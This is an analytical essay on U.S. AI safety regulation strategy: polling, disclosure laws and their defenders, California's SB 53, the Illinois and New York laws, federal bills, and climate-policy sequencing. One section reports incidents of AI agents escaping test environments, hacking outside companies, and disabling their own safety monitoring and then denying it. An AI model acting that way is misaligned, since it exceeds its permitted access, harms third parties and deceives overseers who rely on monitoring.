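- In a nationally representative survey, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

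None of these questions offered a choice between a strict law and a modest one. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with incident reports. A January 2025 AI Policy Institute poll in Public Citizen's collection came closer. It found that 73% supported requiring both safety standards and approval from a government board before release, with equal support in both parties. Because the question combined the two policies, the result doesn't show how many people would support approval alone. The question also apparently didn't mention any drawbacks, such as slower access to new medicines or products.

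Even solid support may put little pressure on politicians. According to AI Directory, people asked by the polling firm Ipsos what is on their minds usually mention the economy and immigration before AI. A legislator can disappoint these voters on AI without losing many of them. It is also unclear which party they would reward, since 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

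Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them about the risk but wanted more public support before acting. Opponents of regulation, by contrast, are organised and well funded. In April 2026 The Verge reported that Leading the Future, a political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president and two technology investors, had raised $140 million. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards, had $50 million in cash.

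Few people have yet shown that they will do much about AI risk. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that, at last count, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington against superintelligence. The message may be part of the problem. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100. That is awkward for ControlAI and PauseAI, whose case rests on extinction, and suggests that AI Now's concerns about jobs and personal data may be easier to organise around.

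Likely presidential candidates seem to distinguish a general pause on AI from a local grievance. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), several Democrats avoided endorsing Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, while some of them took a hard line on data centres.

### Where the strict strategy could fail

People who support a strict law because they fear extinction have to assume that the law would prevent it. A licensing law in one country might not, if developers elsewhere carried on. PauseAI accepts that no country will hold back for long while its rivals continue, so it wants a treaty, which would be more effective but much harder to achieve. Scher and colleagues add that progress in AI could make the agreement they propose less effective, so delay might reduce its value even if governments eventually signed.

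They also have to assume that a strict law would take effect in time. Short timelines are one of their main reasons for dismissing gradual reform, but strict laws can also be slow. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If the critical period came within that time, much of the law would not yet be in force.

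AI Now's argument depends on what would happen without the weak law. If a state would otherwise pass something stronger, blocking a federal ceiling protects that stronger law. If the alternative is several years with no law, blocking the weak one also deprives the public of the disclosure that AI Now considers urgent.

The case for pressing for strict rules now is easier to make for one organisation than for the whole safety movement. Dickens can recommend working on strong laws partly because other people are already working on weak ones. If every group switched to campaigning for licensing or a treaty, nobody would be left to defend SB 53 or get incident reporting through the next legislature, and an extra campaigner might then do more good working on those weaker measures.

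## Do disclosure rules create groups that defend them?

Supporters of modest rules often expect a disclosure law to gain defenders over time. This can happen only if companies publish information, people outside the companies come to depend on it, and those people organise when someone tries to take it away.

### Where the chain can break

Companies may never have to publish anything useful. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it called for hospitals to report serious errors publicly. Two weeks later, 51% of people polled had heard of the report. According to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002), the main associations of doctors and hospitals feared lawsuits and embarrassment, while patients had no comparable organisation. Three years after the report, Congress had still not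 passed a reporting law.

People may also ignore what they are entitled to see. A 1959 American law requires labour unions to disclose their finances so that members can spot corruption. For decades, a member who wanted the forms had to visit a government reading room or pay for copies by post. The Labor Department answered only 8,000 requests in 1997, when the law covered 13 million members. Most users of the forms were academics or business groups.

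Even people who regularly read disclosures may not depend on them. In 1995 and 1996, about a third of American shoppers said a food label had recently made them stop buying a product, roughly the same share as before the government required detailed labels. People who only occasionally look at labels are unlikely to campaign for them.

The last difficulty is that anyone can benefit from published information without helping to defend the law that requires it, so each reader has a reason to leave that work to others. Disclosure laws therefore rely heavily on organisations that already exist for other purposes, such as environmental groups and pension funds.

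Pensions avoid most of these problems. Retirees know how much they receive and notice quickly if it stops, whereas someone who loses access to a safety report can't know what was in it. So if a disclosure law has effective defenders, they are more likely to be a few organisations that use the information in their work than the general public.

### Which disclosure laws improve

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied why some disclosure laws improve over time while others become a formality. Their 2002 paper covered six American cases. In their 2007 book, *Full Disclosure*, they examined eighteen American and international policies and concluded that such policies often fail or backfire.

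They called a disclosure system sustainable if it improved in three ways: it covered more of the problem, its information became more accurate, and more people used it. These are the results for the six cases in the paper:

| What had to be disclosed | Main users | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances (1933) | Investors, analysts, stock exchanges | Improved in all three ways |
| Mortgage lending (1975) | Community groups, reporters, bank regulators | Improved in all three ways |
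| Toxic releases (1986) | Environmental groups, reporters, regulators | Wider coverage and use, but doubtful accuracy |
| Nutrition (1990) | Shoppers, health groups | Mixed, with some setbacks |
| Union finances (1959) | Academics, business groups | Very little improvement by 2002 |
| Hospital errors (proposed 1999) | Patients, large employers | No federal law by 2002 |

*What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, the book's fifth chapter, sorts fifteen American policies by whether they had support from organised users and from companies that gained from disclosure themselves, perhaps because their records looked better than their rivals'. Policies with both kinds of support generally improved. Those with organised users alone moved forward and back as scandals and elections changed the balance, and those with neither tended to decay. Companies usually began to see an advantage in disclosure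 only once a working system existed or looked inevitable, so an industry that opposes a law at first may later support it.

Mortgage disclosure shows how much users can matter. Community groups wanted to prove that banks were refusing to lend in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Congress passed a disclosure law in 1975, by 47 votes to 45 in the Senate, but at first banks only had to keep basic figures at their offices. Two years later, a second law required banks to meet the credit needs of the communities where they operated, and required regulators to consider banks' lending records when deciding on mergers. Community groups could then use the disclosed figures to ask regulators to block a merger, and in 1989 the Federal Reserve refused one on these grounds. Banks promised $8.8 billion in community lending and investment between 1977 and 1991, and more than $1.09 trillion between 1992 and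 2000.

The same groups campaigned for better data, and in 1989 Congress made lenders report applicants' race, sex and income. The groups had a strong reason to defend disclosure because a stricter law let them use the data. This complicates the choice between modest and strict rules, since people may defend a modest rule only after a strict one gives them a use for the information.

Who has to disclose also matters. State laws on publishing the addresses of released sex offenders have expanded quickly, and Washington State's legislature strengthened its version in six different years between 1994 and 2005. The people these laws burden have almost no political influence, but AI developers have a great deal, so laws requiring them to disclose are unlikely to expand as easily.

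The study is limited evidence about durability. Fung and his colleagues scored the policies largely by judgement, and they measured whether policies improved rather than whether they lasted. The union law lasted for decades even though hardly anyone it was meant to help used it. Organised users may therefore matter more for keeping a law useful than for keeping it in force.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

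The Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of industrial pollution, is probably the most instructive example for AI, because opponents weakened it and its users then got the changes reversed.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public soon learned that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar plant in West Virginia. In 1986 Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies, with a small provision requiring manufacturers to report each factory's releases of listed chemicals every year. Manufacturers got the requirement narrowed, and even the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to run the database of reports, considered the reporting burdensome paperwork.

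The first figures had more effect than almost anyone expected. Large companies such as Monsanto and 3M promised deep cuts, and reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall may not have been real, since companies estimated their own releases and could change their methods without notice. Over the same period, the government more than doubled the number of listed chemicals and extended the rules to power plants and mines. Some companies that had already reduced their pollution supported covering industries that had been left out.

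By the 2000s the database had users beyond the local residents it was meant to inform. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, found that nearly all of the EPA's programme offices used it. The tax authorities used it to enforce a tax on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and 41 states used it to help enforce other environmental rules. Investment advisers, labour unions and university researchers used it too.

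The attempt to cut back the Toxics Release Inventory came from inside the government. The White House budget office wanted to reduce paperwork and pressed the EPA to let more factories file a short form that left out the quantities they had released. Factories could already use this form for most chemicals if they released no more than 500 pounds a year. In 2005 the EPA proposed raising the limit to 5,000 pounds and considered collecting reports only every other year.

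More than 100,000 people and organisations commented. The vast majority opposed the proposals, and about 30 supported them. Only about 5,000 of the comments were distinct, which suggests that campaign groups had organised most of the response. State attorneys general, researchers and members of both parties in Congress also objected. The EPA dropped the proposal for reporting every other year and lowered the proposed limit to 2,000 pounds, but it still adopted the weaker rule in December 2006. GAO estimated that more than 3,500 factories would no longer have to report any details of their releases.

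The users kept fighting the EPA's rule. Twelve states sued the agency in November 2007, according to the California Attorney General's *Brown Sues EPA For Subverting Toxic Disclosure Rules* (2007). ISHN's *EPA petitioned to increase access to Toxic Release Inventory* reported that 238 organisations signed a letter urging the agency to settle and abandon the rule. In March 2009 Congress restored the old requirements through a spending law. Crowell's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* credits the provision to Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had also backed the original requirement in 1986.

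This is good evidence that a disclosure law can gain defenders who influence policy. They softened the cuts and then helped to reverse them after two years of weaker reports. But they could not stop the EPA in 2006, and they won in Congress only after an election brought in a friendlier president. They also faced fairly weak opposition. The EPA estimated that the rule would save industry only about $6 million a year, and the National Mining Association, whose members reported the largest releases, said it would do little or nothing for them. A company defending a trade secret worth billions would probably fight much harder.

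The defenders also had twenty years to come to rely on the database. An AI disclosure law passed in 2025 may not have that long before the critical period.

### California's law in its first eleven months

Under SB 53, developers publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models. They send confidential incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the largest developers also send it confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

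Journalists and campaigners can't obtain the confidential material through public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would be able to see incident reports, possibly with parts blacked out. The state will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Until then, the public has no official count of the reports companies have filed.

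There are reasonable grounds for keeping the incident reports secret, since a detailed account of a security failure could help someone repeat it. But most people who might have defended the law can't come to depend on reports that only officials can read. The toxic release database suggests that government users can be valuable allies, so the emergency office might eventually defend the law. It would be less independent than a newspaper or a campaign group, because a governor who wanted to weaken the law could tell the office to stay quiet.

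Some outsiders have already used the public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's published framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI denied the accusation and said those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Supporters of disclosure had hoped that outsiders would use the law this way, to compare a company's behaviour with its published promises.

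But the watchdog could do little more than complain. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. ARI points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Community groups could use mortgage data to threaten a bank's merger, but SB 53 gives AI watchdogs no comparable power, so they have less reason to build their work around its disclosures.

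Researchers are another possible group of defenders. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by specialists from several institutions, gives detailed advice on implementing SB 53, including how specific safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. By publication, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. This shows how few people have this expertise and how many of them may end up working for the companies they study, though it doesn't discredit the advice.

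So far, the law's most powerful supporters may be the companies it regulates. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and in August 2026 OpenAI said the state should amend it to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Two of the largest AI developers now publicly support the law, and a divided industry was one of the best signs in the older cases. But their support could fade if disclosure became costly, and neither company depends on the information the way the tax authorities depended on pollution data.

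According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California has also passed one law that creates state-approved auditors whom developers can choose to hire, and another that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. Auditors would therefore gain more from a new law that made audits compulsory than from defending SB 53 as it stands.

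### Did the law make companies report misbehaviour?

The disclosures that most alarmed state legislators in 2026 were about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems or working around restrictions. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies.

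SB 53's incident rules did not require either company to publish these accounts. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four main kinds of incident that a company must report:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm
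- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

In one of the best-known cases, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state has made no public ruling on Anthropic's cases, but most would probably fall below the threshold too, since Anthropic described their impact as minimal.

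Deception is the most likely exception, because it can count as a reportable incident even if no one is injured. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. That might qualify if it increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even then, SB 53 would require only a confidential report to the state, normally within 15 days. The companies may have had other legal duties, such as telling the owners of the systems their agents had entered, but SB 53 did not require them to tell the public.

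Journalists and researchers who used these accounts therefore depended on the companies being willing to publish them. Repealing SB 53 would not directly take the accounts away, so these users have little reason to defend the law. They might have more reason to campaign for a broader law that required publication.

Some politicians reacted that way. Pho reported that Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill Newsom had vetoed, thought Newsom should have signed the stricter one. In September Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting and verify what companies say. American financial disclosure also improved mostly after scandals exposed its gaps, so a weak disclosure law can attract reformers before many users depend on it.

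### A law that paid its supporters

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, should have been much easier to defend. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, factories, electric cars and home improvements. Companies announced most of the resulting investment in Republican-held districts, even though no Republican in Congress had voted for the law. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the energy credits in full, because businesses in their districts were counting on them.

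In July 2025 Congress cut much of the law anyway. The credit for buying an electric car ended that September, seven years early. Most credits for home energy improvements ended in December. New wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so nearly all who had defended the credits voted to cut them.

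Some parts survived. Congress kept long-term support for nuclear power, geothermal energy, carbon capture and large batteries, but added restrictions on Chinese suppliers. It extended a credit for cleaner fuels that benefits farmers. Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans, kept its new power to negotiate drug prices, although Congress exempted more medicines for rare diseases. That power is more like a strict rule than a payment, and it survived even though a rich, well-organised industry opposed it.

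Republicans may have ended the energy credits to help pay for the expensive tax cuts that the bill extended. The credits' defenders may also have had too little time. Many of the promised factories were unfinished after three years, so people who might have worked in them did not yet have jobs to lose. Voters may also have attributed new factories to the companies that built them rather than to a federal law.

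These reasons help explain why Congress cut the law, but not why it spared some parts. Party alliances seem more important there. Nuclear power, carbon capture and farm fuels had support from industries with long-standing Republican ties, while President Trump had attacked wind power and electric cars for years. Spreading money across districts gave some Republicans a reason to object to the cuts, but not a strong enough one to make them vote against their party's main bill.

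If billions of dollars could not win reliable defenders in three years, campaigners should not expect published safety plans to do so. Disclosure laws have the advantage of costing the government very little, so Congress can't pay for a tax cut by repealing them. But congressional leaders could still use the same kind of package to override them, by attaching a ban on state AI laws to a large spending bill. A member who liked SB 53 would then have to oppose the whole bill to save that law.

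## Do modest rules lead to stricter ones?

American rules for frontier developers have become stricter since 2025, and members of Congress are now proposing much stricter ones. People who backed modest laws as a first step can reasonably see this as a ratchet, in which modest laws lead to stricter ones, but more dangerous AI could also have produced both. Climate researchers have faced the same problem for years and have worked out what evidence would prove a ratchet.

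### How an early policy can lower barriers

*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) tries to explain how governments get from weak climate policies to strict ones. A longer working paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), begins by pointing out that most economists recommend putting a price on carbon emissions, yet in 2016 such prices covered only about 13% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and most were low. Governments relied mainly on subsidies and technical standards, which economists usually consider a more expensive way to cut emissions.

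Their explanation is that several barriers limit how strict a policy can be, and at any given time one of them is the tightest. An early policy helps if it eases that barrier. The government can then tighten its rules until it meets the next one. Pahle and colleagues describe four barriers:

- Cost: strict rules are expensive while clean technology is expensive. In 2000 German solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. The government guaranteed producers a high price, which gave them a protected market while they improved, and renewable power later came close to fossil fuels in cost.
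- Opposition: the companies that would bear most of the cost fight the rule. Subsidies can create companies that lobby for the policy, and exemptions can quiet its opponents. By 2016 Germany had exempted more than 2,100 companies from some or all of the charge that paid for renewable power. They used about a quarter of the country's electricity.
- Weak institutions: a government may lack the staff to run a strict policy. California gave its climate programme to the Air Resources Board, which had built up an expert staff over decades of regulating air pollution.
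- Free riding: a place that acts alone pays the cost while everyone shares the benefit, and some of its industry may leave. But early rules can also spread. California can set its own vehicle emission limits with federal permission, and other states can adopt them. Federal standards have repeatedly become stricter through this process.

Germany and California both raised their targets. In the early 2000s, each aimed to get 20% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2020. Germany later raised this to 30% and added a target of at least 80% by 2050. California raised its target to 33% and then to 50% by 2030. The new industries also helped defend the policies. Green businesses were prominent in the campaign against a 2010 ballot measure that would have effectively repealed California's climate rules.

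Germany's charge on electricity bills rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. The increase caused a public outcry, and the government had to redesign its subsidies to control the cost. Pahle and colleagues think this reform was probably essential for the expansion to continue.

Two of the world's most advanced climate programmes can illustrate a theory but not test it, because they leave out places where the sequence failed. Pahle and colleagues say a convincing case must show that a barrier existed, how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard.

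Supporters of sequencing also argue against starting with strict rules. According to Legal Planet's *The Inflation Reduction Act and the Sequencing of Climate Policy* (2022), carbon prices that governments enact against stiff opposition often end up as token prices with plenty of loopholes.

A subsidy for solar power makes the next climate rule cheaper to obey and creates companies that want it, but an AI disclosure law, such as a duty to publish a safety plan, does neither directly. The nearest AI equivalent of a cheaper solar panel would be a cheaper and more reliable safety test. An audit requirement would do more than a disclosure law to produce one, because it gives auditors paying customers. Disclosure laws look more useful against the other two barriers, because a state office that handles incident reports can gain some expertise and other states can copy an existing law.

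### A test across countries

*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examines whether the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters followed the same pattern, adopting carbon pricing only after building up other climate policies.

The working paper *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022) sorts national climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations, voluntary agreements and carbon prices, and six sectors, such as transport and buildings. A country scores one point for each combination of type and sector it has used, up to 48. To find the usual order, the paper compares every pair of policy types to see which one countries tended to adopt first.

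Fifteen countries in the sample had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. Carbon pricing came last when the researchers pooled all fifteen, and it tended to come last in 12 of them individually. On average, these countries had used 29.5 combinations by the time they adopted a carbon price, while countries without one had used only 23.9 by 2020.

The researchers then matched each adopting country with a randomly chosen one that had not yet adopted, and repeated this 1,000 times. The adopters had about 11 more combinations, a statistically significant difference. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though this result depended more on which countries were in the sample.

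This is good evidence that the strictest policies usually come late, but weaker evidence that earlier policies cause them. Linsenmeier and colleagues say the relationship is not necessarily causal. Some countries may find every kind of climate policy easier to pass, perhaps because they are richer or have less oil and gas to protect, and the link weakened when the researchers accounted for such differences. A government that already plans a carbon price may also pass other policies first to soften its effects. And the sample has fewer independent cases than countries, because Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Britain all got their carbon price through the same European scheme.

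Countries that adopted carbon pricing more recently did so with fewer other policies in place, after allowing for differences between them. Cheaper technology and the chance to copy other countries may explain this. The average gap between adopting other policies and adopting a carbon price was still 5 to 18 years, depending on the country. By contrast, American states went from their first frontier AI disclosure law to a compulsory audit in about nine months.

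### From SB 1047 to three federal proposals

SB 1047 would have made developers liable in court for catastrophic harm, which put it on the fourth step of the ladder. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment observed that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Three states have since enacted laws. Most of the comparison below comes from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois statute. New York's start date comes from Fox News (2026), and its fines are those Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the law.

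| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
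| Highest step reached | Second: incident reporting | Second: incident reporting | Third: outside audit |

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The other two laws follow the pattern of California's SB 53, which also bars developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers.

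New York's law was weakened before the governor signed it. It lost its ban on releasing certain models and, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, its audit duty, and its largest fine was cut from $30 million to $3 million. These changes brought it much closer to California's SB 53, though it still went slightly further by setting a shorter deadline for incident reports and creating an office to oversee the law. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York kept a single audit for newly covered developers, but Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the only one of the three states to require an independent audit.

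Illinois then enacted the audit requirement that New York had given up. Once a year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety to check its compliance and internal controls. The auditor must explain every way the developer fell short and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

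Illinois has reached only the easier half of the third step, because its audit checks developers mainly against frameworks they wrote themselves. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, wanted a stricter audit in which outside evaluators would judge the risks themselves and decide whether a model was ready for release.

The three federal proposals would go to the fifth step. According to Hashim and colleagues, under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones, though the details differ considerably.

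Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would skip most of the fourth step and still reach the fifth. Independent organisations, rather than government staff, would examine the models.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but it is the clearest example of a fifth-step rule because its licensing requirement would make developers wait for permission even when nobody had found a problem.

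The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines all five steps. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks and incident reports, as in the state laws, along with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model. Hashim and colleagues add that models would have to meet government safety standards and that government evaluators would test them before companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development.

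None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Enacted laws have moved only from the second step to the third. Legislators can introduce a strict bill that has no chance of passing, so these proposals are much weaker evidence of a ratchet than the Illinois law.

### What the state laws contributed

The clearest contribution of modest rules is text that other legislators could reuse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Illinois's law uses the same figures. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats the definition almost word for word. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in these state laws and in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

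Shared definitions save drafting time and spare legislators another argument about which companies to cover, but they leave other important questions open, such as what counts as a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026 that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, an event could be a critical safety incident even if it harmed no one, so the draft could have covered some of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out. But it omitted cases in which a model deceives its developer, which SB 53 includes.

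Copying doesn't always make a law stricter either. California's law helped weaken New York's bill by giving negotiators a milder text to settle on, but it also helped strengthen a bill in Illinois, where legislators could add to it.

The earlier laws may also have made companies more willing to support the Illinois bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, including its audit, and OpenAI spoke in favour of aligned rules across the three states. A company that already has to publish a framework in two states gives up little by publishing it in a third. Dougherty reports that the bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

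This fits fairly well with what Pahle and colleagues say a ratchet requires. Industry opposition was a barrier, the earlier laws plausibly reduced it, and a stricter law followed. The claim that the earlier laws reduced opposition is the weakest of the three. OpenAI and Anthropic may have accepted the audit because it was cheap, or because they wanted a good reputation after a worrying year. Anthropic had also supported mandatory disclosure before any state required it.

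The rest of the industry softened its opposition less. Trade groups including NetChoice and TechNet fought the audit, arguing that certified auditors and agreed safety standards didn't exist yet. In sequencing terms, their objection was that institutions were too weak. SB 53 had done little to strengthen them, but Illinois passed the requirement anyway and gave everyone until 2028 to prepare.

A company that accepts a modest rule may still resist a stricter one. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected. Pressure from advocates seems to have mattered more than the company's experience with state law.

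The state laws may also have pushed Congress to act by creating rules that differ from state to state. Pahle and colleagues describe this as a possible climate strategy, where a patchwork of state rules frustrates companies until they want a national one. In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for replacing a patchwork with uniform standards. But companies that want uniform rules will usually be happy with weak ones, so this pressure can produce a federal law that isn't strict.

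### What else could explain the rise

The strictest American AI oversight of 2026 came from the Trump administration, which opposed state AI laws. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the administration took a series of steps that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers a de facto licensing system. An executive order of June 2 had said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December a White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

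A model's frightening abilities explain the administration's move towards licensing better, and much more simply, than the idea that state disclosure laws lead to stricter rules. The administration didn't need supporters of SB 53 to push it, and it would have been unlikely to listen to them.

The sponsors of the new federal bills also talk mostly about recent dangers. Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, pointed to developers losing control of AI agents and to faster-than-expected progress. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and incidents are easier to use in a speech than compliance frameworks. Still, these accounts fit the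 timing of the bills.

The FRONTIER Act changed considerably within five months. The July version already had an emergency power and tiered duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, only developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending would have needed a published framework and an annual audit. But ARI objected that the bill left developers to decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model. By December, Trahan had revised the bill to let the government block such a model.

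No state enacted another frontier safety law on this pattern in between, so a new state law can't explain the change. The public did learn of many more incidents involving AI agents. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a July statement asking the government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents a separate bill, on monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, as a direct response to that statement.

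Congress also had strict proposals before any state passed a frontier safety law, so legislators evidently didn't need SB 53 to think of strict rules. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in 2023 that included licensing. In December 2024, senators from both parties introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a bill that would put the office in the Commerce Department. The following year, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed compulsory government testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.

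The Illinois audit is harder to explain by incidents alone. TechNet argued against it in committee on May 20, before the public knew about most of the cases of AI agents misbehaving. But the hearing came after the Mythos announcement, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos at the signing. He also mentioned an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility. Fear of more capable models probably helped the audit pass, while most of the rest of the bill came from the California and New York laws.

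The evidence that modest rules lead to stricter ones is fairly good in Illinois but poor at the federal level. Earlier laws made Illinois's slightly stricter law easier to write and probably easier to pass. More capable models, incidents and public concern explain most of the federal interest in blocking releases, though federal drafters could still borrow from state laws once they had decided to act.

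### Evidence that could settle the question

The next state laws will help test whether modest rules lead to stricter ones. If they do, states that already have a disclosure law should be more likely to adopt audits or standards than similar states without one, even though everyone has read about the same incidents. If incidents matter most, both groups should be about equally likely to adopt strict rules. Michigan and Massachusetts could be informative, because legislators there can now copy SB 53, copy Illinois's law or write something stronger.

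A simple count of states would be misleading, however, because California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they acted. Such states might pass both disclosure laws and audit requirements regardless of which came first. Climate researchers had the same difficulty separating the effect of earlier policies from the effect of the kind of country that adopts them. A fair comparison would need states with similar politics and similar AI industries, and there may be too few of them.

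The timing of stricter bills would also help show whether modest laws lead to them. If they do, rules should keep tightening during quiet periods, as new auditors gain customers and officials gain experience. If bills become stricter only in the months after an alarming incident and then stall, earlier laws are probably contributing little. Illinois' audits won't begin until 2028, so it will be some time before anyone can tell whether the requirement has made auditors a political force.

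Researchers could also examine how companies and legislators behaved in negotiations. Successive drafts would show which parts drafters copied and which they added after an incident. Lobbying records might show whether developers that already comply with SB 53 oppose an audit less than developers that don't. Interviews with legislative staff could reveal whether a company said it would accept a bill because it matched existing law. This kind of evidence would reveal much more about causes than the order of events can, and the people involved are more likely to remember accurately if researchers interview them soon.

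### Small requests and large ones

Advocates sometimes defend modest laws by citing the foot-in-the-door effect, a finding from psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked some of them to display a tiny safe-driving sign. Of that group, 76% agreed to the large sign, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request.

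The effect was much smaller in later experiments. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, the 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues that Dickens cited, combined the results and found a real but small effect. Nearly half the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Jerry Burger's 1999 review concluded that several psychological processes are involved and that some make people less willing to help. For instance, people may feel pressured by a second request and refuse it.

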